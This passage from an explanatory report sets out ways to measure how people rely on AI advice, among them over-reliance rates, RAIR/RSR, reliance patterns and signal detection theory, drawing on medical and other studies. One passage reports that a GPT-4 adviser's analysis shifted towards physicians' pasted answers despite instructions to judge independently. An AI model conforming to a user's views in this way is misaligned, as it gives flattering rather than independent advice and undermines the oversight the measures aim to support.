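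The eight who had recorded a diagnosis changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings, and on only 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate (94% versus their 90%). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a related pattern in 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether either answer was correct.

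Answering first made the veterinary radiologists slightly less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% for radiologists who saw its flags immediately and 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With so few participants, differences this small may be due to chance. The protocol mattered less for critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists confirmed 67% of the AI's flags for these findings if they saw the flags immediately and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. An average over all findings would therefore overstate the protocol's effect on critical ones.

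Studies of doctors disagree about whether AI advice should come before or after the doctor's own diagnosis. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when the advice came after. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4, found no significant difference between the two orders. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the physician first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

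That trial also revealed a problem with measuring switches when the adviser is a chatbot. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. If an AI's advice shifts towards the person's first judgement, the two will disagree less often, and some of their agreement will come from the AI adjusting to the person.

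Making a first judgement may also do little to stop people from following wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge the probability of guilt in three criminal cases. The last case came with an AI assessment that contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were correct at first. After they saw it, 43.2% were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the assessment before judging.

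Agreement rates would have missed most of this damage. Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the wrong assessment, 58 gave the correct answer, and 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which an agreement rate would count as overriding the AI.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. In such systems, officials see the computer's assessment first and then confirm or change it, without recording their own. An organisation that buys AI to save work would naturally choose this design, because staff who must give a first judgement have to do the whole task themselves. But asking for a first judgement need not take longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists spent about three minutes on each image whether or not they gave a judgement before seeing the AI's.

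Officials disagree with RisCanvi in only 3.2% of cases. Agudo and colleagues point out that only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. The contrast is worrying, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all assessments and the second only the high-risk ones. The records also don't show how often officials would have reached the same conclusion without the system.

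### Acting on alarms and accepting silence

Many AI systems flag possible problems and otherwise stay silent. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on such a system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is not acting when there is no alarm. In a 2006 study with simulated unmanned aircraft, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that false alarms reduced compliance, while missed events reduced reliance, so people spent more time checking for themselves.

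A single agreement rate combines how often people accept an AI's flags with how often they accept its decisions not to flag. Suppose a screening AI flags 100 of 1,000 cases. One reviewer accepts the 900 unflagged cases without looking and dismisses 43 of the flags. Another acts on every flag and also finds 43 suspicious cases among the unflagged ones. Both have an agreement rate of 95.7%, but only the second could catch a danger that the AI missed. The approval rates that companies report for AI agents have the same weakness if most of the actions people approve are harmless.

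In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the AI flagged only 11% of the findings. Someone who marked every finding as absent without looking at an X-ray would therefore have agreed with it 89% of the time, the same rate as the radiologists who answered before seeing its output. The order mainly affected how radiologists responded to flags. Those who saw the AI's output from the start confirmed 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who answered first. When there was no flag, the two groups agreed that the finding was absent 93% and 92% of the time.

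People can miss dangers by trusting an AI too little or too much. The AI missed 9% of the critical findings, but the radiologists working with it missed 14% or 15%, so they must have dismissed some correct alarms. This is a failure of compliance, and more trust in the AI would have helped. Reviewer A has the opposite problem of trusting the AI too much when it labels a dangerous case "safe" and gives no alarm.

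Reporting agreement separately for alarms and silences is better, and it can be done without knowing the correct answers. But it would still barely show the difference between A and B on the dangerous cases, because nearly all silences are justified. If the AI were silent on 900 cases, eight more missed dangers would raise the rate of agreement with its silences by less than one percentage point.

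## Accuracy of acceptances and overrides, decision by decision

An organisation that knows which of the AI's answers were right can judge each acceptance and override separately. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer accepted or overrode its answer. Reviewers A and B have the same number of decisions in each cell.

| | AI right (950 cases) | AI wrong (50 cases) |
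|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 931 correct acceptances | 26 cases of over-reliance |
| Overridden | 19 cases of under-reliance | 24 correct overrides |

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice = 26 / 50 = 52%

under-reliance rate = right advice overridden / all right advice = 19 / 950 = 2%

People caught the remaining 48% of wrong advice, which is the catch rate. These rates can be calculated without the person's first judgement and, unlike the phi coefficient, they don't depend on how often the AI is wrong.

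The reviewers look much worse by their over-reliance rate than by their final accuracy of 95.5%, because they accept more than half of the AI mistakes they are supposed to catch. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates have to be read together, since a reviewer can improve one at the expense of the other. A reviewer who accepted everything would have an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%.

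Researchers often report only over-reliance or only under-reliance. Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report over-reliance, eight report under-reliance, and five report over-reliance but not under-reliance. A training course that made people more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong, would look like a success if researchers checked only over-reliance.

### Equal accuracy from opposite changes

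Schoeffer and colleagues use the four cells to explain how reliance determines accuracy. With every cell expressed as a share of all decisions,

final accuracy = correct acceptances + correct overrides

AI accuracy = correct acceptances + overrides of right advice

Subtracting the second line from the first gives what the person adds to the AI, which is correct overrides minus overrides of right advice. For A and B that is 2.4% − 1.9%, or half a percentage point. People can improve on the AI's accuracy only by overriding it, and only if more than half of their overrides are correct. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who overrides more than 10% of its advice will do worse than the AI alone, because only 5% of the advice is wrong and so fewer than half of the overrides can be correct.

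Reviewers who behave very differently can reach the same final accuracy. A reviewer who overrode the AI only five times, correctly each time, would finish with 955 correct answers, as A and B do, but would catch only 10% of the AI's 50 errors. A reviewer who overrode it 95 times, catching all 50 errors but rejecting correct advice 45 times, would also finish with 955.

Schoeffer and colleagues are particularly concerned about experiments on interventions, such as adding explanations to the AI's advice. Two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people override the AI more and the other makes them override it less. For example, a hospital might give reviewers like A and B either a warning about the AI's weaknesses or a reassuring account of its strengths.

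| | Before | After the warning | After the reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 931 | 926 | 945 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 24 | 39 | 20 |
| Final accuracy | 95.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| All overrides | 43 | 63 | 25 |
| Over-reliance rate | 52% | 22% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The warning and the reassurance improve accuracy equally, but the warning more than halves the share of AI errors that reviewers accept, while the reassurance increases it. The reassured reviewers become more accurate because they stop rejecting good advice, which more than makes up for the four additional errors they accept. If those four errors are dangerous, the reassurance makes the hospital's patients less safe even though accuracy improves.

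This can happen with real interventions. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people accept more or less advice regardless of whether it was right. When the AI is more accurate than its users, accepting more of its advice will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they have become no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Adding the first judgement

Like the agreement rate, the four cells include cases in which the person had already given the AI's answer. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI whose advice is right in ten cases and wrong in ten, and a person whose first judgement is right in ten of the twenty. If eight of those ten correct judgements happen to be in cases where the AI is also right, the person will score well on right advice without having assessed any of it.

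To solve this, they look only at cases in which one of the two, the first judgement or the advice, is correct and the other is wrong. They divide these cases into two groups and calculate a rate for each.

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first judgement was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first judgements kept / cases where the first judgement was right and the AI wrong

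For A and B, RAIR is 171 of 190, or 90%, and RSR is 24 of 38, or 63%. The best possible score on each measure is 100%.

The reviewers' under-reliance rate is only 2%, but the 19 overrides it counts are 10% of the cases in which the AI could have corrected them. Of their 26 acceptances of wrong advice, RSR counts only the 14 in which they gave up a right answer. In the other 12, they had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

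A third measure, accuracy under initial disagreement, puts all the disagreements together:

accuracy under initial disagreement = correct final decisions after a disagreement / all initial disagreements

A and B get 171 + 24 = 195 of 228 right, or 86%. A reviewer who switched to the AI's answer every time would get 190 right, or 83%, with an RSR of zero. Because the AI is right in five out of six disagreements, the combined measure mostly reflects RAIR and depends little on whether people can resist wrong advice.

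RAIR and RSR can also show whether a person does better than the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition, which assumes that people never change an answer the AI confirms, as

RSR × cases where only the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right

For A and B, the left side is 24 and the right side is 19, their numbers of correct and mistaken overrides. The condition is hard to meet if the AI is much better than the person. With a RAIR of 80%, a reviewer would reject correct advice in 38 of the 190 cases, and even with a perfect RSR would only match the AI's accuracy.

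### What an experiment with explanations found

Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures in an online experiment with 200 participants, one of whom they excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave a first judgement, then saw an AI's answer and could revise. Half the participants saw only the answer. The others also saw an explanation that highlighted the words in the review that had most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers selected the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

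| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The small difference in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance, and not simply by making people follow the AI more often, which would also have lowered RSR.

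The evidence that explanations raised RAIR is stronger than the evidence that they did not lower RSR. The RSR estimates are imprecise enough that explanations could have lowered RSR by as much as ten points, about as much as they raised RAIR. A non-significant difference in an experiment of this size is weak evidence that explanations are harmless when the AI is wrong.

Participants in the answer-only group switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (RAIR), and in 28.1% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (an RSR of 72%). Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced almost the same figures. Schemmer and colleagues also take the group's RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switch rates suggest otherwise. The high RSR reflects a general reluctance to change answers,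 which also explains the low RAIR.

A simple check is to add the two measures. If people switch to right and wrong advice equally often, RAIR and RSR add up to 100%, however often they switch. The sum was 101% for the answer-only group and 108% for the group with explanations. For A and B it is 153%. The chance level in the 2022 paper is instead 50% on each measure, but a person who keeps 70% of first judgements at random would score 70% on RSR and 30% on RAIR without using any judgement.

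The experiment also measured trust with a questionnaire. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. This is consistent with trust making people more willing to switch but no better at choosing when to switch.

The task was so hard that unaided participants did little better than guessing, so they had little knowledge with which to assess the advice. Schemmer and colleagues add that having to answer first may have anchored people to their own judgement and lowered RAIR. Where collecting a first judgement is impractical, they suggest estimating it with a statistical model of how people decide the same cases without AI.

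### Eight patterns of reliance

RAIR and RSR use four of the eight possible combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. Federico Cabitza and colleagues use all eight, coding each step as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For example, 100 means that the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final decision was wrong. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues name each pattern and link it to a bias that might encourage it.

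| Pattern | Name | Associated bias | Cases for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency | 12 |
| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 0 |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | Self-anchoring bias | 19 |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation | 171 |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias | 14 |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion | 24 |
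| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 0 |
| 111 | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias | 760 |

"Over-reliance" here covers any switch to the AI's answer, so "beneficial over-reliance" is what most people would call taking good advice. "Self-anchoring bias" means clinging to one's own first answer, and "algorithmic aversion" means reluctance to follow a machine. These two labels are more doubtful, because a record of right and wrong answers doesn't show why someone gave them. A doctor who keeps a correct diagnosis against wrong advice may simply have looked carefully at the scan. A person can also have good reasons for a decision that turns out badly.

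Every other measure in this section can be calculated from the eight counts. RAIR is 011 / (011 + 010), and RSR is 101 / (101 + 100). The counts also include cases that the narrower measures ignore, such as 001, in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong but the person's final answer is right. This is more likely on questions with many possible answers, because the person can use part of the AI's reasoning to reach a third answer.

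Campagner and colleagues applied measures based on these patterns to four medical studies, of MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but much of that agreement existed before they saw the advice. One measure, the influence index, is the increase in agreement with the AI between the first judgement and the final decision. Its highest value was 0.27, for X-rays. The index rises whether clinicians switch to correct or incorrect advice, so it has to be read alongside the error patterns.

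### A single score for appropriate reliance

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combine the patterns into one number that they want developers, hospitals and regulators to use. They tested it on six diagnostic tasks with more than 300 medical professionals, who recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, saw the AI's advice, and then recorded both again. The score is

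appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 000 with lower confidence + 111 with higher confidence) / all cases

The last two terms give credit for becoming less confident in a shared mistake and more confident in a shared correct answer. The score averaged 0.28 across the six tasks (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.33). It was lowest for reading ECGs (0.17) and highest for spinal X-rays (0.39). On the paper's grading scale, a score of at least 0.6 is "excellent", a score from 0.2 to 0.3 is "poor", and anything below 0.2 is "insufficient" and calls for corrective measures.

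Before any changes in confidence, A and B score (171 + 24 + 0) / 1,000, or 19.5%, which is insufficient. The score is low because the denominator includes all 1,000 cases. In 760 of them, the reviewer and the AI were both right from the start, and each of those cases lowers the score as much as a mistake does unless the reviewer became more confident. If A's confidence had risen in all 760, A would have scored 95.5%, or "excellent", with the same decisions.

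A flawless reviewer would score even lower, at 5%. Suppose someone judges all 1,000 cases correctly at first, with complete confidence, and overrides all 50 of the AI's errors. Their confidence is already at the top of the scale, so it cannot rise when the AI agrees, and only the 50 overrides count towards the score.

If the score is read as a measure of how often the AI's advice helped, a low score is not a sign of poor reliance, because advice can do little for a doctor who is already right and certain. On that reading, the grading scale is misleading. Apart from changes in confidence, people earn credit almost only when they and the AI disagree at first. In the six tasks, the AI contradicted the first diagnosis in 27% of cases. An average score of 0.28 may therefore reflect how seldom doctors and the AI disagreed as much as how well the doctors handled the disagreements.

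Cabitza and colleagues also compared the two errors clinicians can make after disagreeing with the AI, and these results are more informative. When clinicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer roughly four to six times as often as they gave it up. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. These ratios correspond roughly to an RSR above 80% and a RAIR of about a third. The direction of the results is consistent throughout the paper, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The paper gives different averages in its text and its table for both comparisons, and puts the overall gain in accuracy at 2 percentage points in one place and 3.5 in another.

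From this, Cabitza and colleagues argue that neglecting good advice is a more common and more consequential problem in medical diagnosis than following bad advice. Their results support the first claim, at least for these tasks and for clinicians who had to give their own answer first. The second would require knowing how much harm each mistake could do, which their averages don't take into account. A's mistakes are also fairly evenly divided. A rejected good advice 19 times and gave up a correct answer for bad advice 14 times, but eight of those 14 were dangerous cases passed as safe.

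### The same mistakes over different denominators

A and B each switch from the right answer to the AI's wrong one 14 times. How bad this looks depends on what the 14 cases are divided by.

| Divided by | Number of cases | Share misled |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the first judgement was right and the AI wrong | 38 | 37% |
| All wrong advice | 50 | 28% |
| All initial disagreements | 228 | 6.1% |
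| All right first judgements | 798 | 1.8% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 1.4% |

Researchers use several of these denominators, sometimes under the same name. Dividing by the first gives one minus RSR. Raees and Papangelis, in an appendix of definitions, use the third to calculate over-reliance. Campagner and colleagues use another measure, the error rate in agreement, which divides the 26 acceptances of wrong advice by the total of 957 acceptances, giving 2.7%. The standard over-reliance rate divides the same 26 by the AI's 50 errors, giving 52%.

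*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament with 23 experienced quiz competitors. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer together. The headline result is that teams over-relied on the AI only 1.7% of the time.

That 1.7% is a share of the 666 decisions in which the team's first answer was right. In 604 of them, at least one of the AI teammates had given the same answer, so the team had little reason to doubt itself. In the other 62, neither AI agreed with the team, and the team gave up its correct answer in eight (12.9%). The 12.9% is the better comparison for the 37% of A and B. Both tournament percentages are approximate because the paper's counts of right and wrong first answers add up to more than the 1,440 decisions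 it reports.

The quiz players were still much harder to mislead than A and B, but 12.9% is more than seven times the published 1.7%. Comparing that 1.7% with the 28% of correct answers that people abandoned in the hotel-review experiment would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

The tournament also shows that RAIR depends heavily on what people record as their first judgement. Teams failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9% of the cases where they had started out wrong, which suggests a RAIR of about 96%. But in most of those cases they had been unsure of their first answer or had none. When they had been confident, they failed to adopt the right answer 16.9% of the time. People give up a guess more readily than an answer they are confident in, so an organisation that makes people enter a first answer in every case may raise their RAIR without improving their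 judgement.

Agreement from an AI also influenced teams, which RAIR and RSR are not designed to capture because they exclude cases where the AI confirms the initial answer. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% when neither AI had given the team's wrong answer. Excluding confirmations makes sense when there is one adviser and the aim is to find out who changed whose mind, but confirmation may be the main problem when there are several advisers.

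Campagner and colleagues prefer measures that divide by all cases. They argue that RAIR and RSR, like the switch rate, are harder to interpret and less precise because they use only part of the data. RSR does lose precision this way, since the RSR of A and B is calculated from only 38 of 1,000 cases. Dividing by 1,000 gives a smaller number with a smaller margin of error, but it adds no evidence about how people respond to wrong advice.

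Another drawback of large denominators, for anyone worried about overtrust, is that the rate falls when the AI improves. If the AI made ten errors in 1,000 cases instead of 50, and reviewers gave in to the same share of its errors, the share of right first judgements lost to bad advice would fall from 1.8% to less than 0.4%. There would be fewer mistakes in total, but that isn't evidence that reviewers have become better at dealing with the AI's errors, and their RSR would still be 63%.

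### Splitting the measures by severity

Reviewers A and B score the same on every measure so far, but their scores differ when calculated separately for ordinary errors and high-stakes failures.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate, all errors | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Over-reliance rate, ordinary errors | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Over-reliance rate, high-stakes failures | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
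| RSR, all errors | 24 of 38 (63%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| RSR, ordinary errors | 24 of 30 (80%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| RSR, high-stakes failures | 0 of 8 (0%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

A is clearly the better reviewer on ordinary errors but the worse one on high-stakes failures. An organisation that tested its staff only on common mistakes would promote A.

RSR and the over-reliance rate measure different things about the dangerous cases. B's RSR is perfect, yet B still passes two dangerous cases as safe. B made the same mistake as the AI on those two from the start, so RSR excludes them. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring whether the AI leads people astray, but shared mistakes harm patients too. If a reviewer could recognise only one dangerous case in ten unaided and kept to that answer, the reviewer would pass the other nine as safe. On high-stakes failures, the reviewer's RSR would be 100%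 and the over-reliance rate would be 90%.

An organisation concerned with safety should therefore start with the over-reliance rate on high-stakes failures, or equivalently the catch rate, which is 0 of 10 for A and 8 of 10 for B. This can be calculated without reviewers' first judgements. RSR then helps to explain a bad result. A recognises eight of the ten dangerous cases unaided but then gives in to the AI, so more training in recognising them would do little. A reviewer who missed most of them unaided might need that training.

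Right advice should be split the same way. Some of the 19 pieces of right advice that A and B each override might be correct warnings of danger, and dismissing a correct warning can do as much harm as accepting a false reassurance. The invented data do not show how many are warnings, but a real audit should record the number. Otherwise, a reviewer who resists the AI's dangerous errors could also get credit for resisting its correct warnings.

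The only additional information this requires is a severity label for each case. Ideally, people who have not seen the reviewers' decisions would assign the labels by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise, labelers might classify an error as minor because a respected colleague had missed it. The small number of cases is a harder problem. The difference between 0 of 8 and 8 of 8 is unmistakable, but real reviewers are more likely to score something like 3 of 8 and 5 of 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

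Researchers seldom report anything of this kind. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, the most common measure. Ten report RAIR, nine report RSR and five report accuracy under initial disagreement. None of the measures listed in the review separates errors by severity.

The choice of tasks is part of the reason. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, mostly recruited online, and many of the tasks, such as identifying birds, solving mazes or spotting fake hotel reviews, had no dangerous errors to separate out. A few tasks involved serious decisions, including medical diagnosis, drug prescription and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. For these, researchers could label the AI's errors by severity and recalculate the rates from data they already have. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary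 radiologists, which reported critical findings separately from the rest, shows this is feasible.

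## Signal detection: telling wrong advice from right advice

A reviewer can catch more of an AI's errors either by getting better at recognising them or by overriding the AI more often, and the over-reliance rate falls in both cases. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where a listener who says "yes" more readily will report more of the real tones but also more tones that weren't there.

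Signal detection theory uses the same data as the over-reliance and under-reliance rates to calculate two numbers. Sensitivity (d′, or "d prime") measures how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence of an error the person needs before overriding the advice.

### Overrides as error reports

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They therefore treat an error as the signal and a person's report of it as the response. When the AI gives advice, overriding it counts as reporting an error, so overriding wrong advice is a hit, accepting wrong advice is a miss, and overriding right advice is a false alarm. The hit rate is the catch rate (24 of 50, or 48%, for reviewers A and B), and the false-alarm rate is the under-reliance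 rate (19 of 950, or 2%).

The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every piece of advice. Wrong advice looks more suspicious on average, but some of it looks fine and some right advice looks odd, so the levels of suspicion for the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer overrides the advice whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those centres.

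d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. For both A and B,

d′ = −0.05 − (−2.05) = 2.00

c = −½ [−0.05 + (−2.05)] = 1.05

A reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 who saw one wrong and one right piece of advice side by side would pick out the wrong one about 92% of the time. A and B still accept half of the AI's errors because their criterion is high. At a criterion of zero, they would be as likely to accept wrong advice as to override right advice.

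*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same theory to people who monitor AI systems. Overseers have to notice cues, such as an odd output, and interpret them until they have gathered enough evidence to intervene. Poor attention or training can make them miss cues. Their earlier beliefs, and the downsides they expect from a mistake or an intervention, affect how they interpret the cues they notice.

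To count hits and misses, someone has to decide what an error is. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfair outputs, which an organisation can identify only after choosing a standard of fairness. A hiring system that selects men and women at different rates may be unfair by one standard and fair by another, so the same override could be a hit or a false alarm.

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using the theory to evaluate operators' trust in large language models in nuclear power generation. The main worry there is hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. Researchers could compare how much operators trust a model with how much it deserves trust, and so detect both misuse of unreliable models and disuse of reliable ones. Putting the proposal into practice would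 require a rule for scoring answers that are partly right.

### What a general warning changes

Suppose a hospital tells A and B to be more careful with the AI, without telling them anything about where it fails. They lower their threshold but learn nothing new about any case. The theory predicts their new rates from d′ and c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The table keeps d′ at 2.0 and varies only the criterion.

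| Criterion | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 6 of 950 (0.7%) | 96.0% |
| 1.05 (A and B) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 19 of 950 (2.0%) | 95.5% |
| 0.60 | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52 of 950 (5.5%) | 93.1% |
| 0 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 150 of 950 (15.8%) | 84.2% |

A warning that moved the reviewers from the second row to the third would reduce both over-reliance and accuracy without changing how well they tell wrong advice from right advice.

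The hypothetical warning and reassurance in the previous section raised accuracy equally, but their effects on d′ and c differed. The warning, which described the AI's particular weaknesses, raised d′ from 2.00 to 2.73 and lowered c to 0.59. The reassurance raised d′ to 2.30 and c to 1.41. Both made the reviewers better at telling right advice from wrong, but the warning helped more and also made them more willing to override the AI.

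Real data can show whether people need better judgement or a different criterion. *Beyond AI advice* applied signal detection theory to ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. If an override is the response, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%, so d′ is about 0.43 and c is about −0.63. The paper counts following right advice as a hit, so its criterion has the opposite sign. In their own disagreements, A and B have a d′ of 1.62 and a c of 0.47.

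People in these data sets were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong and too ready to reject advice, but the relative importance of these two problems varied. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, so simply accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. For classifying book reviews as positive or negative, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in d′ would have made much difference. Explanations did not consistently improve d′ in the four data sets that included them.

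*Beyond AI advice* recommends avoiding the problem by having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. However, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with advice, which would matter a great deal if those errors were dangerous.

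### The best criterion depends on error rates and costs

No criterion is best in every situation. A reviewer should override a piece of advice if accepting it would do more expected harm than overriding it, which means that

P(wrong | x) × cost of an accepted error > P(right | x) × cost of a wrong override

where x is how suspicious the advice looks, and correct decisions cost nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the advice is wrong are the odds before the reviewer looked, P(wrong)/P(right), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more often wrong advice looks that suspicious than right advice does. Rearranging the inequality, the reviewer should override when the likelihood ratio exceeds

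β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a wrong override / cost of an accepted error]

To turn β* into a criterion, put the midpoint between the bell curves at zero, so that their centres are at d′/2 and −d′/2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is then

½(x + d′/2)² − ½(x − d′/2)² = d′x

The best threshold is the point where this equals ln β*, so

c* = ln β* / d′

If 5% of the AI's advice is wrong, and accepting wrong advice is as bad as overriding right advice, β* is 95/5 = 19 and c* is ln 19 / 2.00, or 1.47. A and B have a criterion of 1.05, so they override too readily. At 1.47 they would catch only 16 of the AI's 50 errors instead of 24, but they would make 13 fewer wrong overrides, and their accuracy would rise to 96.0%. A criterion of 1.05 would be ideal if accepting wrong advice were about 2.3 times as bad as overriding right advice.

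Now suppose, leaving ordinary errors aside, that one piece of advice in 100 is a dangerous failure, and that accepting it does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override. Then β* is 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, and c* is almost zero. By this standard, the same reviewers are far too accepting. At a criterion of zero they would catch 84% of the failures but also override 16% of right advice. Including the 40 ordinary errors hardly changes this. If accepting one of those does as much harm as a wrong override, and accepting one of the ten failures does 100 times as much, the average error does 20.8 times as much, and c* is −0.05.

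The calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise the dangerous failures as well as they recognise other errors. If they cannot tell these failures from right advice at all, a lower threshold that makes them override 16% of right advice will catch only about 16% of the failures. The calculation also assumes that someone has decided how serious each kind of mistake is, which the next section covers, and that people keep to the threshold that suits the true error rate. In practice, their threshold tends to shift when errors are rare.

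### Comparing the person and AI with an ideal combination

Many experiments with automated aids define the signal differently. The signal is something in the world, such as a tumour or a weapon, and the response is the person's final "yes, it's there". Researchers measure the d′ of the person alone, the aid alone and the person with the aid. If the two make independent errors and someone combines their evidence in the best possible way,

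d′ (combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could together reach a d′ of √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. If the person's d′ with the aid is below 2.5, they are using the aid poorly, even if they do better than they would alone.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) compared people's aided performance with seven statistical models of how two decision-makers could combine their judgements, including the ideal one. People's sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models. They did about as well with an aid that gave only yes-or-no judgements as with one that gave graded judgements, which suggests that they used little of the extra detail.

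In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's discrimination, but people used better aids less efficiently, capturing a smaller share of the possible improvement. The 60% aid could offer little improvement. If it was equally accurate on cases with and without a signal, its d′ was about 0.5, and it could raise a person's d′ from 1.5 to only 1.58. Under the same assumption, the 96% aid had a d′ of 3.5 and could have raised the person's d′ to 3.8.

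Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, repeated the finding with 127 people and also varied the task's difficulty. Aided performance was always below the ideal, but the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the two situations in which people should have relied on the aid most. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their dependence enough as the aid gets better or the task gets harder, which makes them substantially less accurate than they could be.

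These experiments found disuse, whereas most of the worry about AI is about overtrust. The same person can ignore a lot of good advice and still accept the aid's most dangerous mistakes. An aided d′ calculated over all cases does not distinguish disuse from overtrust.

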